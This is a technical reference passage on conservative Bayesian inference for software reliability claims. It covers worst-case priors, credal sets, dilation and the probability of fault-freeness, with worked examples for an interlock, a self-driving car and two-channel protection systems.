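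The shortcut treats the interlock as a device known to fail about four times in 100,000 demands on average, and such a device would almost never complete that many without a failure. The assessor actually believes the interlock is very probably much better than that, but possibly much worse. If it is much worse, it will fail during the next 100,000 demands, but only the first failure matters, because it ends the failure-free record. Averaging P before raising it to a high power loses the distinction between this uncertainty and a known failure rate.

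The result for b = y gives a better shortcut. Failure-free testing never lowers the guaranteed confidence in y below 1 − x, so the survival probability is always at least (1 − x)(1 − y)ᵐ. For the interlock and 100,000 demands, this bound is 81.4%, half a percentage point below the exact figure (own calculation).

Salako and Muhammad provide the exact solution. With one confidence bound and no failures, the worst-case prior puts the doubt at the value z that satisfies

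S = (1 − z)ᵐ × (n + m)/n,

where S is the worst-case survival probability, which also has to equal the survival probability calculated from the two-point prior. For m = 1 this reduces to their equation for the expected pfd. As m increases, z falls. For the interlock it is about 0.001 when m = 1 and 0.000048 when m = 100,000 (own calculation). Over a long future, a device with the lower value would almost certainly fail at some point, so a higher value would add little harm and would make the clean test record less likely.

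Salako and Muhammad also compared a complete prior with a partial description of it. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are just enough to support three claims: a 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, a 90.2% chance for the next 500 and an 82.2% chance for the next 1,000. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of P, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. With this partial description, CBI required 46,861 demands for the first claim, 49,322 for the second and 51,882 for the third. The tenfold increase is due in large part to the uniform prior, which puts 99.99% of its weight above 10⁻⁴. The three totals differ because each claim has its own worst-case prior.

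### Borrowing a worst-case prior

The shortcut (1 − h*)ᵐ is conservative because it uses only the number h* and an inequality that holds for every feasible prior. Other quantities calculated from the prior behind h* are not guaranteed to be conservative. The table shows such calculations for the interlock after its 1,000 successes. Each row is the worst-case prior for one of the three questions, and the bold figures are the true worst cases (own calculation).

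| Where the 10% of doubt sits | Expected pfd | Confidence that P ≤ 10⁻⁵ | Chance of surviving the next 100,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.00001 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | **90.1%** | 85.2% |
| 0.000048 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90.4% | **81.9%** |
| 0.00104 | **4.0 × 10⁻⁵** | 96.2% | 87.1% |

No row is the worst in every column. An assessor who used the prior in the top row to calculate the expected pfd would report a figure 21 times too low. If she used the bottom row to calculate the chance of at least one failure, she would get 13%, although her beliefs allow up to 18%.

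Using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another can make the answer too optimistic, but never too cautious. The borrowed prior is still a feasible prior (or a limit of feasible priors), so its answer to the new question can be no worse than the worst case, and it is usually better. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) gave the same warning about the prior that minimises the survival probability. They said it would be wrong to take a percentile of P, or a probability that the software has no faults, from the resulting posterior distribution and treat it as conservative.

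Zhao and colleagues illustrated the mistake in 2020 with the self-driving car. They used the prior that is worst for the expected fatality rate to calculate confidence in a target, and the prior that is worst for confidence to calculate the expected rate. Both results were too optimistic, except at the one mileage where the two priors coincide.

The error is large for the car with 90% prior confidence (own calculation). Borrowing the prior that is worst for the expected rate gives 95.4% confidence, after only two miles without a fatality, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. That would meet the 95% requirement, which takes 69 million miles under CBI. The borrowed prior puts the 10% of doubt on a car that has a fatal event about once in three miles, and two uneventful miles remove more than half of that doubt. The correct prior puts the doubt on a car just slightly more dangerous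 than a human driver, so two miles barely change it and the guaranteed confidence is still 90.0%. Beyond about 96 million miles, the borrowed prior gives 100% confidence, because the fatality rate on which it puts the doubt has by then fallen below the target.

Suppose the car has driven a million miles without a fatality. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in the car's safety gives an expected fatality rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, about nine times lower than that of human drivers. The highest expected rate consistent with the same beliefs and record is 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, 3.6 times higher than that of human drivers.

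## Why a further sound belief cannot weaken the conclusion

An assessor who finds a worst-case answer too cautious to use can look for another belief that she can defend. Adding it cannot make her guaranteed result worse, provided she asks the same question about the same test record. The argument has four steps:

1. With the record, the statistical model of testing and the question fixed, each feasible prior gives one answer by Bayes' rule.
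2. After she adds a belief, a prior stays feasible only if it agrees with the new belief as well as all the old ones. The new credal set is therefore contained in the old one.
3. The lowest value in part of a collection cannot be below the lowest value in the whole collection.
4. Her guaranteed result is the lowest answer in the credal set, so it rises or stays the same.

In symbols, if C₁ is the old credal set, C₂ the new one and A(F) the answer that a prior F gives, then C₂ ⊆ C₁ implies

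min A(F) over C₂ ≥ min A(F) over C₁.

High values of the expected pfd are bad, so its bound is the highest value over the priors, and this bound falls or stays the same when she adds a belief. The number of failure-free demands she needs for a claim cannot rise either, because any record long enough for every prior in C₁ is long enough for every prior in C₂.

The new belief has to be compatible with the old ones. She cannot be 90% confident that P is at most 10⁻³ and only 80% confident that it is at most 10⁻², because any system that meets the first bound also meets the second. No prior satisfies both statements, so the credal set is empty and there is no minimum to report. The belief also has to be sound. The four steps hold for an unjustified belief too, but then she has no right to claim the better number they lead to.

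### When an added belief helps

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) explain that any prior giving a more pessimistic answer than the worst-case prior must violate at least one stated belief. An added belief can therefore improve the result only if it rules out the worst-case prior. Because that prior depends on the question, the same belief can improve the answer to one question without changing the answer to another.

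In the interlock example, the assessor has 90% prior confidence in at most one failure per million demands and a record of 1,000 successes. If she can also rule out any P above 10⁻⁴, the bound on the expected pfd falls from 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. Her 10% doubt was at about 10⁻³ in the old worst-case prior, which she now rules out, and is at 10⁻⁴ in the new one. Her guaranteed confidence that P ≤ 10⁻⁵ stays at 90.1%, and the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 100,000 demands stays at 81.9%, because the worst-case priors for these two bounds have the doubt just above 10⁻⁵ and at 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, both of which she still allows (own calculation).

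Salako and Zhao point out that when the record is free of failures, a floor on P does not change the guaranteed confidence in a target. The worst-case prior puts the favourable belief at y and the doubt just above b, and a floor below y excludes neither value. The floor does exclude many priors, such as those that give some probability to a perfect system, but these were among the most optimistic in the set. After a failure, placing the favourable belief close to zero can reduce confidence the most, so a floor then matters a great deal.

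Ruling out the worst-case prior does not always strengthen the conclusion, because other priors may give answers just as bad or almost as bad. So an expert gains nothing by adding only that every value of P below y has some probability. To strengthen the conclusion, she has to exclude those other priors as well, which usually requires a numerical belief.

An assessor can sometimes weaken a belief without changing the guaranteed result. If she states one confidence bound and no failures have been observed, "at least 90% confident" gives the same guarantee as "exactly 90% confident". The looser statement adds only priors with less doubt in the bound, and these give more favourable results, so the worst case stays the same.

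### The general problem

The results so far were for one confidence bound. Salako and Muhammad treat any number of them at once by dividing the possible values of P into intervals. The assessor gives interval i a probability qᵢ, and the problem is to minimise

E[f(P)] ÷ E[g(P)]

over all priors that agree with those probabilities. Here g(p) is the chance of the observed record if the pfd is p, and f(p) is g(p) multiplied by the chance of the event she cares about. For r failures in n demands, g(p) is pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ. If the event is survival of the next m demands, f(p) is (1 − p)ᵐ g(p). The expected pfd is 1 minus the survival probability for m = 1, so the same problem covers it. A single confidence bound is the case of two intervals that meet at y.

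For posterior confidence in a target b, f(p) equals g(p) up to b and drops to zero above it. Salako and Muhammad assume that f and g have no such jumps. Zhao and colleagues solved the confidence problem separately.

A search through every possible prior sounds hopeless, but the assessor only has to consider priors that put all of each interval's probability at a single point. Salako and Muhammad prove that for any feasible prior, however complicated, some choice of one point per interval gives exactly the same answer. The proof is by contradiction. Let A be the answer from the complicated prior, and suppose no choice of points gives A. As the points slide along their intervals the answer changes smoothly, so it can never jump over A. All the answers must then lie on one side of it, say below. This means that for every choice of points x₁, x₂ and so on,

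Σ qᵢ f(xᵢ) < A × Σ qᵢ g(xᵢ).

If we draw each point at random from the part of the complicated prior that lies in its interval, the sum on the left averages E[f(P)] and the sum on the right averages E[g(P)], so E[f(P)] is less than A × E[g(P)]. This contradicts the definition of A as E[f(P)] ÷ E[g(P)]. The same argument, with the inequality reversed, shows that the answers cannot all lie above A.

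The problem now has one unknown per interval, the location of its point. The search for the best locations starts with a guess, φ, for the minimum. A prior gives an answer below φ exactly when the average of f(P) − φg(P) is negative. This average is a sum over the intervals, so each point can go wherever f − φg is lowest in its own interval, independently of the others. The resulting prior gives a new φ, and the calculation repeats. Salako and Muhammad report that this process converged quickly in every case they checked.

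For survival with no failures on record, the solutions have a single value z that acts as an attractor. Intervals below z have their probability at the upper end, intervals above z have it at the lower end, and the interval that contains z has it at z. When there are failures, a second, lower value acts as a repeller. Intervals below this value have their probability at the lower end. For the lowest interval, that end is zero, where the probability contributes nothing because a system that never fails could not have produced the observed failures.

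### From a few intervals to a complete prior

An assessor adds a belief when she splits an interval in two and states how its probability divides between the parts. The guaranteed result can therefore only improve or stay the same as she makes more splits. Salako and Muhammad show that if she takes all the probabilities from one complete prior and the intervals shrink towards zero width, the worst-case answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer from that prior. This is because f and g hardly vary within a very narrow interval, so where the probability lies within it hardly affects the answer.

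The table shows this for their uniform prior and the claim of a 99.0% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. The two middle rows use finer divisions into equal intervals and are my own calculation.

| What the assessor specifies | Failure-free demands required |
|---|---|
| Three intervals, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ | 46,861 |
| 10,000 intervals of width 10⁻⁴ | about 6,700 |
| 100,000 intervals of width 10⁻⁵ | about 4,740 |
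| The complete uniform prior | 4,602 |

Nobody could justify 100,000 separate probabilities, so this is not a practical way to shorten a test. But it does show that ordinary Bayesian inference is the extreme case of CBI, in which the assessor has stated a complete prior. How much she gains from a few more statements depends on where they fall. With three intervals, the worst case puts all the probability above 10⁻⁴ at about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where a system still has a small chance of passing. In the finer divisions, most of the improvement comes from cuts in that region.

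### Moving a boundary is not adding a belief

Salako and Muhammad also report a result that seems to contradict the argument. They keep the boundary at 10⁻⁶ and move the other one down from 10⁻⁴, first to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and then to 10⁻⁵, again taking the probabilities from the uniform prior. The number of failure-free demands for the same claim falls from 46,861 to 39,294, then rises to 40,440. (The running text of their paper has 39,394 for the middle figure. Their table has 39,294, and a recalculation agrees with the table.)

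An assessor who lowers a boundary replaces one belief with another that is not stronger, so the number can go up. With the boundary at 10⁻⁴, she believes that P is at most 10⁻⁴ with probability 10⁻⁴. With the boundary at 2 × 10⁻⁵, she believes that P is at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵. The worst-case prior for the first belief gives P ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁵ a probability of only 10⁻⁶, which violates the second belief. The worst-case prior for the second gives P ≤ 10⁻⁴ a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁵, which violates the first. Neither credal set contains the other, so the argument does not establish which belief gives the better result. The same is true of the third boundary.

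The rise and fall come from a trade-off in the middle interval. The worst case puts all of that interval's probability at its upper boundary. How much this probability helps depends on its size and on how likely a system at the boundary is to pass the test. The table shows the product of the two, using the number of demands required in each case (own calculation).

| Upper boundary of the middle interval | Prior probability of the interval | Chance that a system at the boundary passes | Product |
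|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 46% | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 67% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first move cuts the prior probability to about a fifth but makes a pass about 50 times more likely. The second move halves the prior probability again but raises the chance of a pass by less than half. The best single movable boundary is between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. An assessor who can defend all the statements should keep them all. With boundaries at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, she needs about 38,000 demands, fewer than with any of the three sets alone, which is consistent with the argument (own calculation).

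### Other methods that use sets of priors

CBI is one of several methods that work with many priors at once. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. A robust Bayesian calculates the highest and lowest answers that a set of priors gives, and the gap between them shows how much the choice of prior matters. In CBI, the analyst reports only the unfavourable end and checks whether it is good enough.

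A result can meet a safety requirement without being robust. After the interlock's 1,000 successes, and with only the original 90% confidence bound, its expected pfd could be anything from 0 to 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, depending on the prior. This range is too wide for a robust estimate because it leaves even the order of magnitude open, but it satisfies an operator who needs an expected pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. If all the priors instead gave nearly the same figure, and that figure exceeded 10⁻⁴, the result would be robust but of no use to the operator. A lower bound on P would raise the lower end of the interlock's range. A robust Bayesian would count that as progress, but the CBI result would stay at 4.0 × 10⁻⁵.

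Imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out at length in 1991, uses sets of distributions and ranges of probabilities instead of single ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one complete opinion and the whole committee represents what a person believes. The lower envelope is the lowest probability that any member gives to a statement. CBI's guaranteed confidence in a target is a lower envelope calculated after the test.

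People who use the same mathematics can disagree about what the set of priors represents. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) distinguish imprecise from indeterminate probabilities. Probabilities are imprecise when someone has, or ideally should have, one complete prior but has described only part of it. If her probabilities are indeterminate, the set is the complete description, and further questions would not narrow it. The CBI calculations are the same under either view, but an assessor who hopes to improve her result by stating more beliefs is treating her set as incomplete. She may also find it hard to give exact percentages, and Salako and Muhammad suggest that future work could replace each exact qᵢ with a range.

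The decision rule that comes closest to CBI is Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of priors. The rule scores each action by its lowest expected utility over that set and picks the action with the highest score. Salako and Muhammad describe CBI as a special case with two actions, chosen after the test results are known. The utility of accepting the system is its probability of surviving the next m demands, and the utility of rejecting it is the smallest acceptable survival probability. The rule then accepts the system exactly when the worst-case survival probability reaches that level. This comparison leaves out the benefits people lose when a good system is rejected, unless whoever sets the acceptable level has allowed for them.

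### New data can widen the range

The four-step argument applies to added beliefs but not to added data. Adding a belief only removes priors from the set, whereas adding data changes the answer computed from every prior. The range of answers after the test therefore need not lie inside the range before it. It can even be wider whatever the data are, an effect known as dilation.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld give an example with two flips of a coin. Each flip has a probability of exactly ½ of landing heads, but nobody has said how the flips are related. They might be independent, always match, or always differ. Let a be the probability that both land heads, which can be anything from 0 to ½. Before the first flip, the probability of heads on the second is ½ for every value of a. After the first flip, that probability becomes 2a if the first landed heads and 1 − 2a if it landed tails, so in either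 case it can be anything from 0 to 1.

This is awkward for anyone who decides by the worst case. Before the first flip, she would accept a bet that wins £11 if the second flip lands heads and loses £10 if it lands tails, because the expected gain is 50p under every prior. However the first flip lands, she would refuse the bet after seeing it, because under some prior she is certain to lose £10. By her own rule she would do better not to look, even though a familiar result in Bayesian theory holds that free information is always worth having before a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention researchers who encountered dilation in an expert system, a program that reasons from stored knowledge, and suggested not collecting the information that caused it. A safety assessor could hardly defend leaving a test unrecorded for that reason.

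Dilation also occurs with the kind of beliefs that CBI uses. Suppose an assessor is exactly 90% confident that P ≤ 10⁻³ and then watches a single demand. If the system succeeds, her confidence in that bound can be anywhere from 90% to 100%. If it fails, the range is 0% to 90% (own calculation). Her exact figure becomes a range in both cases because she never said where P lies on either side of the bound. CBI uses only the unfavourable end of the range, here the lower one, which is still 90% after a success. A wider range therefore weakens her conclusion only if that end gets worse.

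With three intervals, the lower bound on an assessor's confidence can fall whatever the outcome of a demand. Suppose she assigns a probability of ⅓ to each third of the scale from 0 to 1. After either a success or a failure on one demand, her confidence that P is in the middle third ranges from 20% to 50% (own calculation). One demand provides little evidence about the middle third as a whole, while the way probability is distributed within the three intervals, which her beliefs leave open, has a large effect.

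Wasserman and Seidenfeld worked out when dilation happens for priors with fixed probabilities on intervals. An interval does not dilate if some possible test record fits every value inside it better than any value outside it. Using finer intervals also reduces the share of the prior probability that is affected. With one demand and equal intervals of equal probability, only the middle two dilate, whether there are ten intervals or 100 (calculated from their condition), so the share falls from 20% to 2%. They advised robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation for the time being, but not to dismiss it as unimportant.

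*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives dilation as one reason to study updating rules other than Bayes' rule, including rules under which the range narrows. CBI would lose its present guarantee if it adopted such a rule, because that guarantee concerns assessors who update by Bayes' rule.

Constantinos Goutis, who commented on the 1994 paper, argued that the data in these examples reveal the extra uncertainty rather than create it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed. The exact ½ for the second coin flip hid the fact that nobody had specified how the flips were related. Once the first flip is known, the remedy is to state the missing belief, if there are grounds for it. If the flips are independent, a is ¼, and the range from 0 to 1 shrinks back to exactly ½.

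## Adding a belief that the system may have no faults

An assessor whose only belief is a confidence bound at y cannot bring her worst-case expected pfd below y. One way past this limit is to state a probability α that the system has no faults, so that Pr(P = 0) = α. Strigini and Povyakalo call this property fault-freeness (other authors call it perfection) and count only faults that would make the system violate a safety requirement in its intended use, so a spelling mistake on a display would not count. A proof that a program meets its written specification therefore supports α only as far as the specification captures the safety requirements.

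### What could justify the belief

Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable saying that a system may have no faults than saying that it is too complex to be free of faults but its pfd is probably extremely small. An expert might support the first statement by noting that the system does something simple, that its design is also simple, and that formal verification (mathematical proof about the program) has covered part of it. A second confidence bound far below y would also remove the limit, but the expert would have to judge the extreme tail of her distribution. Her value for α may be 10%, 50% or 90%, and it rests on a different kind of evidence.

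Strigini and Povyakalo make a related point about safety standards, which prescribe development methods for each level of criticality. Suppliers often offer compliance with those methods as their only evidence for a low failure probability, but there is no scientific basis for deriving a figure such as 10⁻⁴ from a set of methods. The methods are meant to produce a system with no faults, and with a simple product they sometimes do, so evidence that a supplier followed them bears more directly on α than on a particular pfd.

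They outline two arguments for a value of α. The first is that a company may have built a series of similar products by the same process and found them all fault-free. The second combines an estimate of how many faults there were before verification with experience of what share the verification steps catch. For example, if programs of this kind contain two faults on average before verification, scattered independently, and verification catches each with probability 0.95, then 0.1 faults remain on average and the chance that none remain is about 90% (own calculation).

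Both arguments assume that somebody knows whether past products were free of faults. Long service without failure and close inspection cannot establish that a product has no faults, because one with a tiny pfd would look the same. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing a pfd of exactly zero with one so small that it makes no practical difference over the period in question. They call this quasi-fault-freeness, and it leaves the worst-case calculation almost unchanged.

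A probability of fault-freeness, α, has two advantages over a small pfd. First, to be 90% sure that a system will handle 10,000 demands without failing, an assessor needs a pfd of about 10⁻⁵, and for ten million demands she needs about 10⁻⁸, but an α of 90% is enough for both. Second, a pfd depends on how often each kind of demand occurs, so it can change when another customer installs the same product, whereas α stays the same if the range of demands and the required responses do.

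### Why the limit at y disappears

Bishop and colleagues added α to the confidence bound from their earlier calculation. The assessor is still 99% confident that P is at most 0.0005, but she now also states how much of that 99% she assigns to P being zero. The table gives their worst-case expected pfd for three values of α.

| Failure-free demands | No stated α | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
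| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010445 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 50 | 0.000573 | 0.000521 | 0.000318 | 0.000118 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000423 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

(Two figures in the last row are slightly too low. A recalculation from the same formula gives 0.000426 for α = 0.1 and 0.000190 for α = 0.5.)

Before testing, the new belief makes almost no difference. The worst case is x + y − xy − αy, and the 1% doubt still accounts for nearly all of it. After 1,000 successes, the doubt matters much less, and most of the remaining risk comes from the belief at or just below y. An assessor who gives 90% to fault-freeness then has a bound about 16 times lower than one who says nothing about it, although they are equally confident in 0.0005.

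The limit disappears because the lowest value in the worst-case prior is now zero instead of y. A system with P = y passes n demands with probability (1 − y)ⁿ, while a fault-free system always passes. With y = 0.0005, a thousand successes multiply the odds of y against zero by 0.61, and ten thousand multiply them by 0.007. However small α is, a long enough record of successes makes zero more probable than y, and the expected pfd falls towards zero.

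The bound falls more slowly than the 2011 paper implies. Bishop and colleagues place all the belief between 0 and y at y, however long the record. This is the worst position for every record in their tables, but not for much longer ones. A system with P = 0.0005 would almost certainly fail before reaching 10,000 successes. After that many, the belief raises the expected pfd more if it is placed at about 0.0002, where a system has a 12% chance of passing. For α = 0.1, the worst-case expected pfd is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the figure that the paper's prior gives (own calculation). Salako and Muhammad's general solution moves the belief in the same way. The bound still approaches zero, but for long records it falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

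Even so, the change is large in practice. The confidence bound alone can never support an expected pfd of 10⁻⁴, however many failure-free demands are observed, but with α = 0.1 about 11,000 are enough. The number falls to about 2,800 with α = 0.5 and to 66 with α = 0.9 (own calculation).

### Using α alone

In the 2011 tables, one column for α = 0.9 also sets the confidence in the bound y at 90%. All the belief that the probability of failure is no more than y is then belief that it is zero, so the value of y does not affect the result. After 1,000 successes, this column gives a conservative probability of failure of 0.000039, not much worse than the 0.000032 for an assessor with the same α who is also 99% confident in a bound of 0.0005. The confidence bound adds little when the belief in fault-freeness is this strong and the record is this long.

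Strigini and Povyakalo studied this simpler case, in which the assessor states only α. They asked how likely the system is to survive m more demands after n successes. Their proof resembles the one for the expected pfd, but uses Hölder's inequality instead of Jensen's. It shows that the worst-case prior puts probability α at zero and the remaining 1 − α, the belief that the system is faulty, at a single value q.

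The answer is especially simple when m = n, which asks whether the system will survive as many demands again as it has already survived. Write s for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that the faulty system passes the first n. The probability of surviving the next n is

S = [α + (1 − α)s²] ÷ [α + (1 − α)s].

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

(1 − α)s² + 2αs − α = 0,

and the positive solution is s = √α/(1 + √α). At this point S equals 2s, so the worst case is

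S = 2√α ÷ (1 + √α).

This derivation was made for this reference. It gives 0.974 for α = 0.9, and for n = 1 it agrees with the 2011 paper, whose table lists a worst-case expected pfd of 0.026334 after one success.

The bound does not depend on the number of demands. An assessor with α = 0.9 can be at least 97.4% sure of a second success after the first, and just as sure of a second million successes after the first million. This is because the worst-case value of q falls as the record grows, so that a faulty system always has the same chance, a little under one half, of having passed every demand so far.

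For other future periods, the result depends only on α and the ratio of m to n. The table shows the worst-case probability of survival (own calculation).

| α | A tenth as many demands | As many again | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 48.1% | 15.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |

As the future period grows, the values in each row fall towards α, the lower bound that fault-freeness guarantees for any period. When the future period is short relative to the record, assurance is good even for modest α. The first column corresponds to Strigini and Povyakalo's example of a protection system that has passed 1,000 demands in testing and expects 100 in its lifetime.

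An assessor might fill in the missing part of the prior, for example by assuming that a faulty system's probability of failure per demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Strigini and Povyakalo show that this assumption is less cautious than it looks, because it implies that faulty systems fail on half their demands on average, and a short record without failures is enough to rule out systems that bad. With α = 0.5 and 1,000 successes, the assumption gives a 0.05% chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands, while the worst case is 17.2%, more than 300 times as high (own calculation).

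They also doubt that α alone would satisfy the public in many industries. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that some flight software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. This meets the literal wording of the regulation that nobody should expect such a failure in the entire life of an aircraft type. But there is a 10% chance that the software does have such a fault, and it might then fail on one flight in a hundred. The assessor would need some evidence that the software would be fairly reliable even with a fault, though far less evidence than she would need to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly.

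Confidence in a non-zero target b also grows with testing. The formula for a single confidence bound applies with y = 0 and 1 − x = α, and gives a guaranteed confidence in P ≤ b of

α ÷ [α + (1 − α)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Someone who is 70% confident that a system has no faults needs about 21,000 failure-free demands to be 95% confident that P ≤ 10⁻⁴, compared with about 30,000 by the classical method (own calculation). Salako and Zhao assume the same 70% confidence for a reactor protection system whose test outcomes may be correlated. They find that failure-free testing cannot undermine confidence in the bound if the system may be fault-free. However, a single failure rules out P = 0 and removes the whole benefit of α.

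### Testing cannot show that there are no faults

Under the same belief, however, the guaranteed probability that the system is fault-free stays at α for any number n of successes. After n successes, the probability of fault-freeness is α divided by the total probability of seeing those successes. The worst case makes this total as large as possible by placing the remaining prior probability, 1 − α, at values of P closer and closer to zero. Faulty systems with such small P are almost as likely to produce n successes as a fault-free system, so in the limit the successes don't help distinguish between them.

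An assessor with α = 0.9 and 10,000 successes can therefore claim an expected pfd of at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, and at least 96% confidence that P ≤ 10⁻⁴. Her guaranteed confidence in fault-freeness is still 90%, as it was before testing (own calculation). This matters when a safety argument uses the probability of fault-freeness itself as an input. For many other purposes it doesn't, because a pfd of 10⁻¹⁵ is practically equivalent to zero over any realistic lifetime.

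A confidence bound helps only a little. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, prove that with the bound included the worst case is

α ÷ [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

Testing can eliminate the prior probability x assigned to values above y, but not the probability assigned to values just above zero, so the guaranteed probability that the system has no faults never exceeds α/(1 − x). For α = 0.9, x = 0.05 and y = 0.001, this guaranteed probability rises from 90% to 92.9% after 1,000 successes and cannot exceed 94.7%.

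The 2011 paper concluded, more optimistically, that enough successes bring confidence in fault-freeness arbitrarily close to certainty. However, its tables mistakenly calculate that confidence from the prior that is worst for the expected pfd, which is not the worst prior for confidence in fault-freeness. For α = 0.5, 99% confidence in a pfd bound of 0.0005 and 1,000 successes, the tables give 62.3%, whereas the 2015 formula gives 50.2% (own calculation).

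If the assessor could rule out every value of P between 0 and y, successes would quickly raise the probability that the system has no faults. With α = 0.5 and y = 0.001, that probability would reach 73% after 1,000 successes and 99.995% after 10,000. Zhao and colleagues consider it unreasonable to rule out those values, since doing so means believing that a program is either perfect or fails, on average, at least once in a thousand demands.

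They look instead for priors that no reasonable assessor would hold, arguing that nobody would normally give a lump of probability to an exact non-zero pfd such as 0.1234, or regard any value as impossible. As an illustration, they then assume that belief about the pfd of a faulty system follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. This alone barely helps, because the worst member of the family is U-shaped and concentrates belief at both ends. Once they exclude U-shaped curves, the same beliefs that stayed below 94.7% give 95.7% after 1,000 successes, 99.3% after 10,000 and 99.9% after 100,000.

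Zhao and colleagues stress that the assessor has to exclude priors before she sees the test results, and that a regulator might reasonably refuse to accept the beta family. They leave open what would happen if the only requirement were a curve with a single peak. Almost all the gain would vanish, because such a curve can have a very tall, narrow peak beside zero and a low, flat tail up to 1. With α = 0.9 and the same confidence bound, a prior of this shape gives only 94.7% after 100,000 successes (own calculation). The beta curves in their example do better because, with U-shapes excluded, they allow only a small amount of belief very close to zero. That limit is a substantial claim about faulty systems and would need its own evidence.

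### Learning from similar systems

Other products of the same development process could provide some of that evidence. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, treat each new program as a random draw from all the programs the process might have produced. Two features of the process matter for their calculation:

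- G is the chance that a product has no faults.
- R is the chance that a product has faults but still passes n demands.

If k products have each passed n demands, the probability of that record is (G + R)ᵏ. This depends only on the sum of G and R, so the assessor cannot tell from the record whether the process makes perfect products or very reliable but imperfect ones. She can learn about G only through her prior beliefs about G and R.

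If she states too few beliefs, failure-free records can increase her worst-case doubt. Suppose she has 5% doubt that G is at least 0.9, and states one similar percentile for R. After ten products with no failures, her worst-case doubt about G rises from 5% to between 5.2% and 5.7%, depending on that percentile. In the worst-case prior, the process that best explains the record makes slightly fewer than 90% of its products perfect, and the rest are faulty but reliable enough never to fail the n demands. Each failure-free record therefore makes this process more probable.

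Zhao and colleagues restore learning by adding two more beliefs. One is a second confidence point for G, here 90% confidence that G is at least 0.99. The other is an upper limit on R that the assessor is certain of. The table shows her doubt that G is at least 0.9, which starts at 5%. I calculated the last entry from their formula.

| Certain upper limit on R | After 10 similar products | After 50 similar products |
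|---|---|---|
| 0.0095 | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.06 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.0999 | 5.2% | 5.6% |

With the tightest limit on R, 50 products cut the doubt to a hundredth of its starting value, but with the loosest they increase it. Zhao and colleagues imagine a plant operator and a regulator who negotiate over the inputs, with the regulator more doubtful about each. When their limits on R are 0.0095 and 0.0098, they end with doubts of 0.05% and 0.12%. If the regulator will accept only a limit of 0.098, she ends with 11%, slightly more than the 10% she started with. Experts would also find R the hardest quantity to judge, because it combines the chance of a fault with how rarely that fault causes a failure.

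If the doubt falls to 0.05%, the assessor can use an α of about 0.9 for the next product from the process. But companies rarely have 50 similar products, and more service time for a few of them helps much less. In a simpler version of the model, having five times as many products reduced the doubt far more than having a hundred times as many demands on each. One component installed at many plants might count as enough products, since each plant places different demands on it.

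### Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

The probability of fault-freeness is an input in its own right when a protection system has two channels and either can shut the plant down. Engineers cannot multiply the pfds of the two channels, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby found a product that is safe to use when channel A is complex and channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect:

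pfd of the system ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is not perfect).

The bound assumes that if B has any fault, it fails whenever A does. Whether B has a fault does not depend on which demand arrives, so the probability that A fails on a demand and the probability that B has a fault can be multiplied once they are known.

In practice the assessor is uncertain about both A's pfd and B's probability of imperfection, and her doubts about them may be linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give a result that holds however they are linked. If she has a confidence bound for each number, the product of the bounds is a bound on the system's pfd, and her doubt about it is at most the sum of her doubts about the two bounds. For example, if she is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's probability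 of imperfection is below 10⁻², she can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷.

The expected pfd is again much less favourable. With the same beliefs it could be about 0.05, because the two 5% doubts might coincide and the system might then fail every time. If she is also certain that the two numbers are below 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (The printed example has 10⁻⁵, because of a slip in one term.)

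### Letting exposure grow with the record

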